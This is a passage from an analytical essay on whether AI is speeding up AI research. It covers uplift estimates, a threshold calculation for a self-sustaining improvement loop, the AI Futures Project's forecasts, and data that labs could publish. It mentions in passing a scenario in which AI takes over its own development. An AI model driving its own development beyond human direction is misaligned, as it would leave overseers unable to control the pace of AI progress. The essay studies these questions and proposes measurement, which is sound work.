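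Tadepalli gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share is 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent.

If the company bought the extra chips because of AI, then AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too. But that part would fade once the company slowed the growth of its research compute, so it shouldn't count towards a loop that could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how much compute its experiments used each quarter.

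### Fifteen percent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues used public figures to estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. For that, the return to research, the response of research effort to ability, and the response of ability to efficiency must multiply to more than one. They set the return to research at 1, because they assume that both efficiency and research effort triple each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that ability rises by about 6.5 ECI points when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$, or 2.72. If $p$ is the proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point, then

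$$1 \times p \times 6.5 > 1 \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

At the threshold, one more point of ability raises research effort by about 15 percent. Efficiency then eventually rises by 15 percent too, which is just enough to add one more point. (The figure is a continuous rate. Compounded, it is 17 percent, the threshold mentioned earlier in connection with TasteVal.)

Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

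To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by $4^{1/16}$, or about 1.09. That 9 percent gain per point is well below the threshold. To reach the threshold, uplift would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

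The fourfold uplift comes from the poll about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point change ends with Opus 4.8, so the two numbers describe different models. Other changes matter much more.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort needed per point | Estimated rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% |
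| Both of these changes | 7% | 3% |
| Efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year | 36% | 9% |
| Ability responds as in the LLaMA models | 25% | 9% |
| Uplift is 1.4 to 2, as in METR's survey | 15% | 2–4% |
| All the uplift came with the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

Using the tenfold growth rate, which is an estimate for all stages of training, raises the return to research from 1 to 2.1. That change alone cuts the threshold by more than half and makes the loop self-sustaining.

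The change to labour's share moves the result the other way, and it is hard to avoid because the poll was about how much more people produce, while research also depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises less than the uplift on human tasks, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour is given a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only $4^{1/3}$-fold, or 1.6-fold, which is 3 percent per point.

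The figure of 6.5 points may be too high. It comes from comparing many models, and newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, so some of the gain attributed to compute may come from methods. The LLaMA models, which share a method within each generation, gain only about 4 points for the same increase in compute. If ability rises less with efficiency, each point must add more to research effort.

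The last row shows how an average can hide a recent rise. If AI gave researchers no help over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold uplift came over the next 8, the recent return would be above the threshold even though the full-period average is below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They conclude that the loop probably wasn't sustaining itself when they wrote in September 2026, but they don't rule out that it will in the near future. In a note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

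Spending data offer a way to estimate the return without asking anyone about uplift. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company divides its budget efficiently,

$$p = \gamma \times S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and $\gamma$ is how much better each AI researcher becomes with one more ECI point. A 2023 study implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.15 to 0.3. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, each point then adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. To reach the threshold of 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half.

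OpenAI's hundredfold rise in six months in the share of research compute spent on internal coding suggests that the company gets much more value from AI in research than it did, though some of the rise could reflect cheaper models or trials that didn't work out. The rise doesn't give the return without a starting point. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so it was at most 1 percent at the start, but it might have gone from 0.1 to 10 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent. It also leaves out salaries, because it covers only compute. The estimate of $\gamma$ is also old and combines two studies of different tasks.

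### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, drew a much stronger conclusion than Cunningham and colleagues had in September. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's doubling and its guess of 80 percent that AI by itself is making progress 1.7 times as fast as before ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent.

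Using several methods, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
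| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The third method is closest to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but it doesn't assume a constant return. Lifland and colleagues infer that each ECI point has recently added more uplift than the last, and they extrapolate that increase. They get the earlier date by assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that the whole speedup is recent. They base the later date on staff reports.

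Whether the return per point is rising depends on the indicator. Staff reports rose from about 4 to about 12 in roughly seven months. At METR's rate, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 17 points in that time, so the increase is 6 or 7 percent a point, slightly less than the earlier 9 percent. Measured by the pace of progress, however, the return per point rises. One version of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is more than 2 percent a point, compared with about 1 percent before May. Both calculations are crude, but they use the same company's data for nearly the same months.

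The dates in the table are close together partly because most of the methods depend on Anthropic's recent figures. If METR's estimate or the staff reports are too high, several forecasts will be too early. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3-fold or 3-fold. Applying the same 80 percent to those values gives an AI contribution of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

The group's forecasts and methods have also changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's central date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then switched from time horizon to coding uplift as their preferred measure. They extrapolated the growth of uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help, so a rise from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling.

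Growth in the combined revenue of AI companies is also an unreliable sign of acceleration, because it depends on each company's share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even without an acceleration at either company.

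A 1.7-fold speedup doesn't by itself contradict the finding that the loop was too weak to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's simple model, where feedback multiplies the pace by $1/(1-k)$, a 1.7-fold speedup corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.4. If the speedup is still growing, $k$ could be higher, so the next few measurements will be more informative than this one. Lifland and colleagues expect it to keep growing, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic removed METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version.

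### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without giving away their methods. The most useful would be:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing
- the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI
- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

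The first two would replace the assumed tripling in both halves of the return to research. Companies would also need to publish the prices they pay. For example, if spending doubles while the average price of chips and labour falls by a fifth, research inputs have grown 2.5-fold. No existing price index fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

They suggest a randomised trial to measure the effect of ability on research. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. If the models were one point apart and results typically varied between similar teams by a factor of about 1.6, the company would need around 170 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the 15 percent threshold. With models five points apart, an effect at the threshold would more than double research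 output, and about seven teams in each group would be enough. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the return is rising.

Such a trial should measure the results of finished research, for example how much training compute the teams' discoveries save, because code volume and self-reported speed have the problems described above. Each team would also need its own realistic amount of compute for experiments. With unlimited compute, the trial would overstate the return, and if the teams shared a small supply, a faster team could slow down the others.

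Randomly reassigning human researchers is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to test how well labour and compute substitute for each other. They would also like to compare what agents, people and mixed teams achieve on real training problems for the same money. METR compared agents with people in this way on the NanoGPT speedrun, but only for one small model.

Companies could also record how researchers divide their time, to see whether reviewing AI's code has become the bottleneck. If a figure is too sensitive to publish, a company could share it with auditors or government officials, as Anthropic did with METR. Auditors who see the same indicators after every new model could estimate the return over several generations, if the company lets them publish the result and enough of the method to make the figures comparable.
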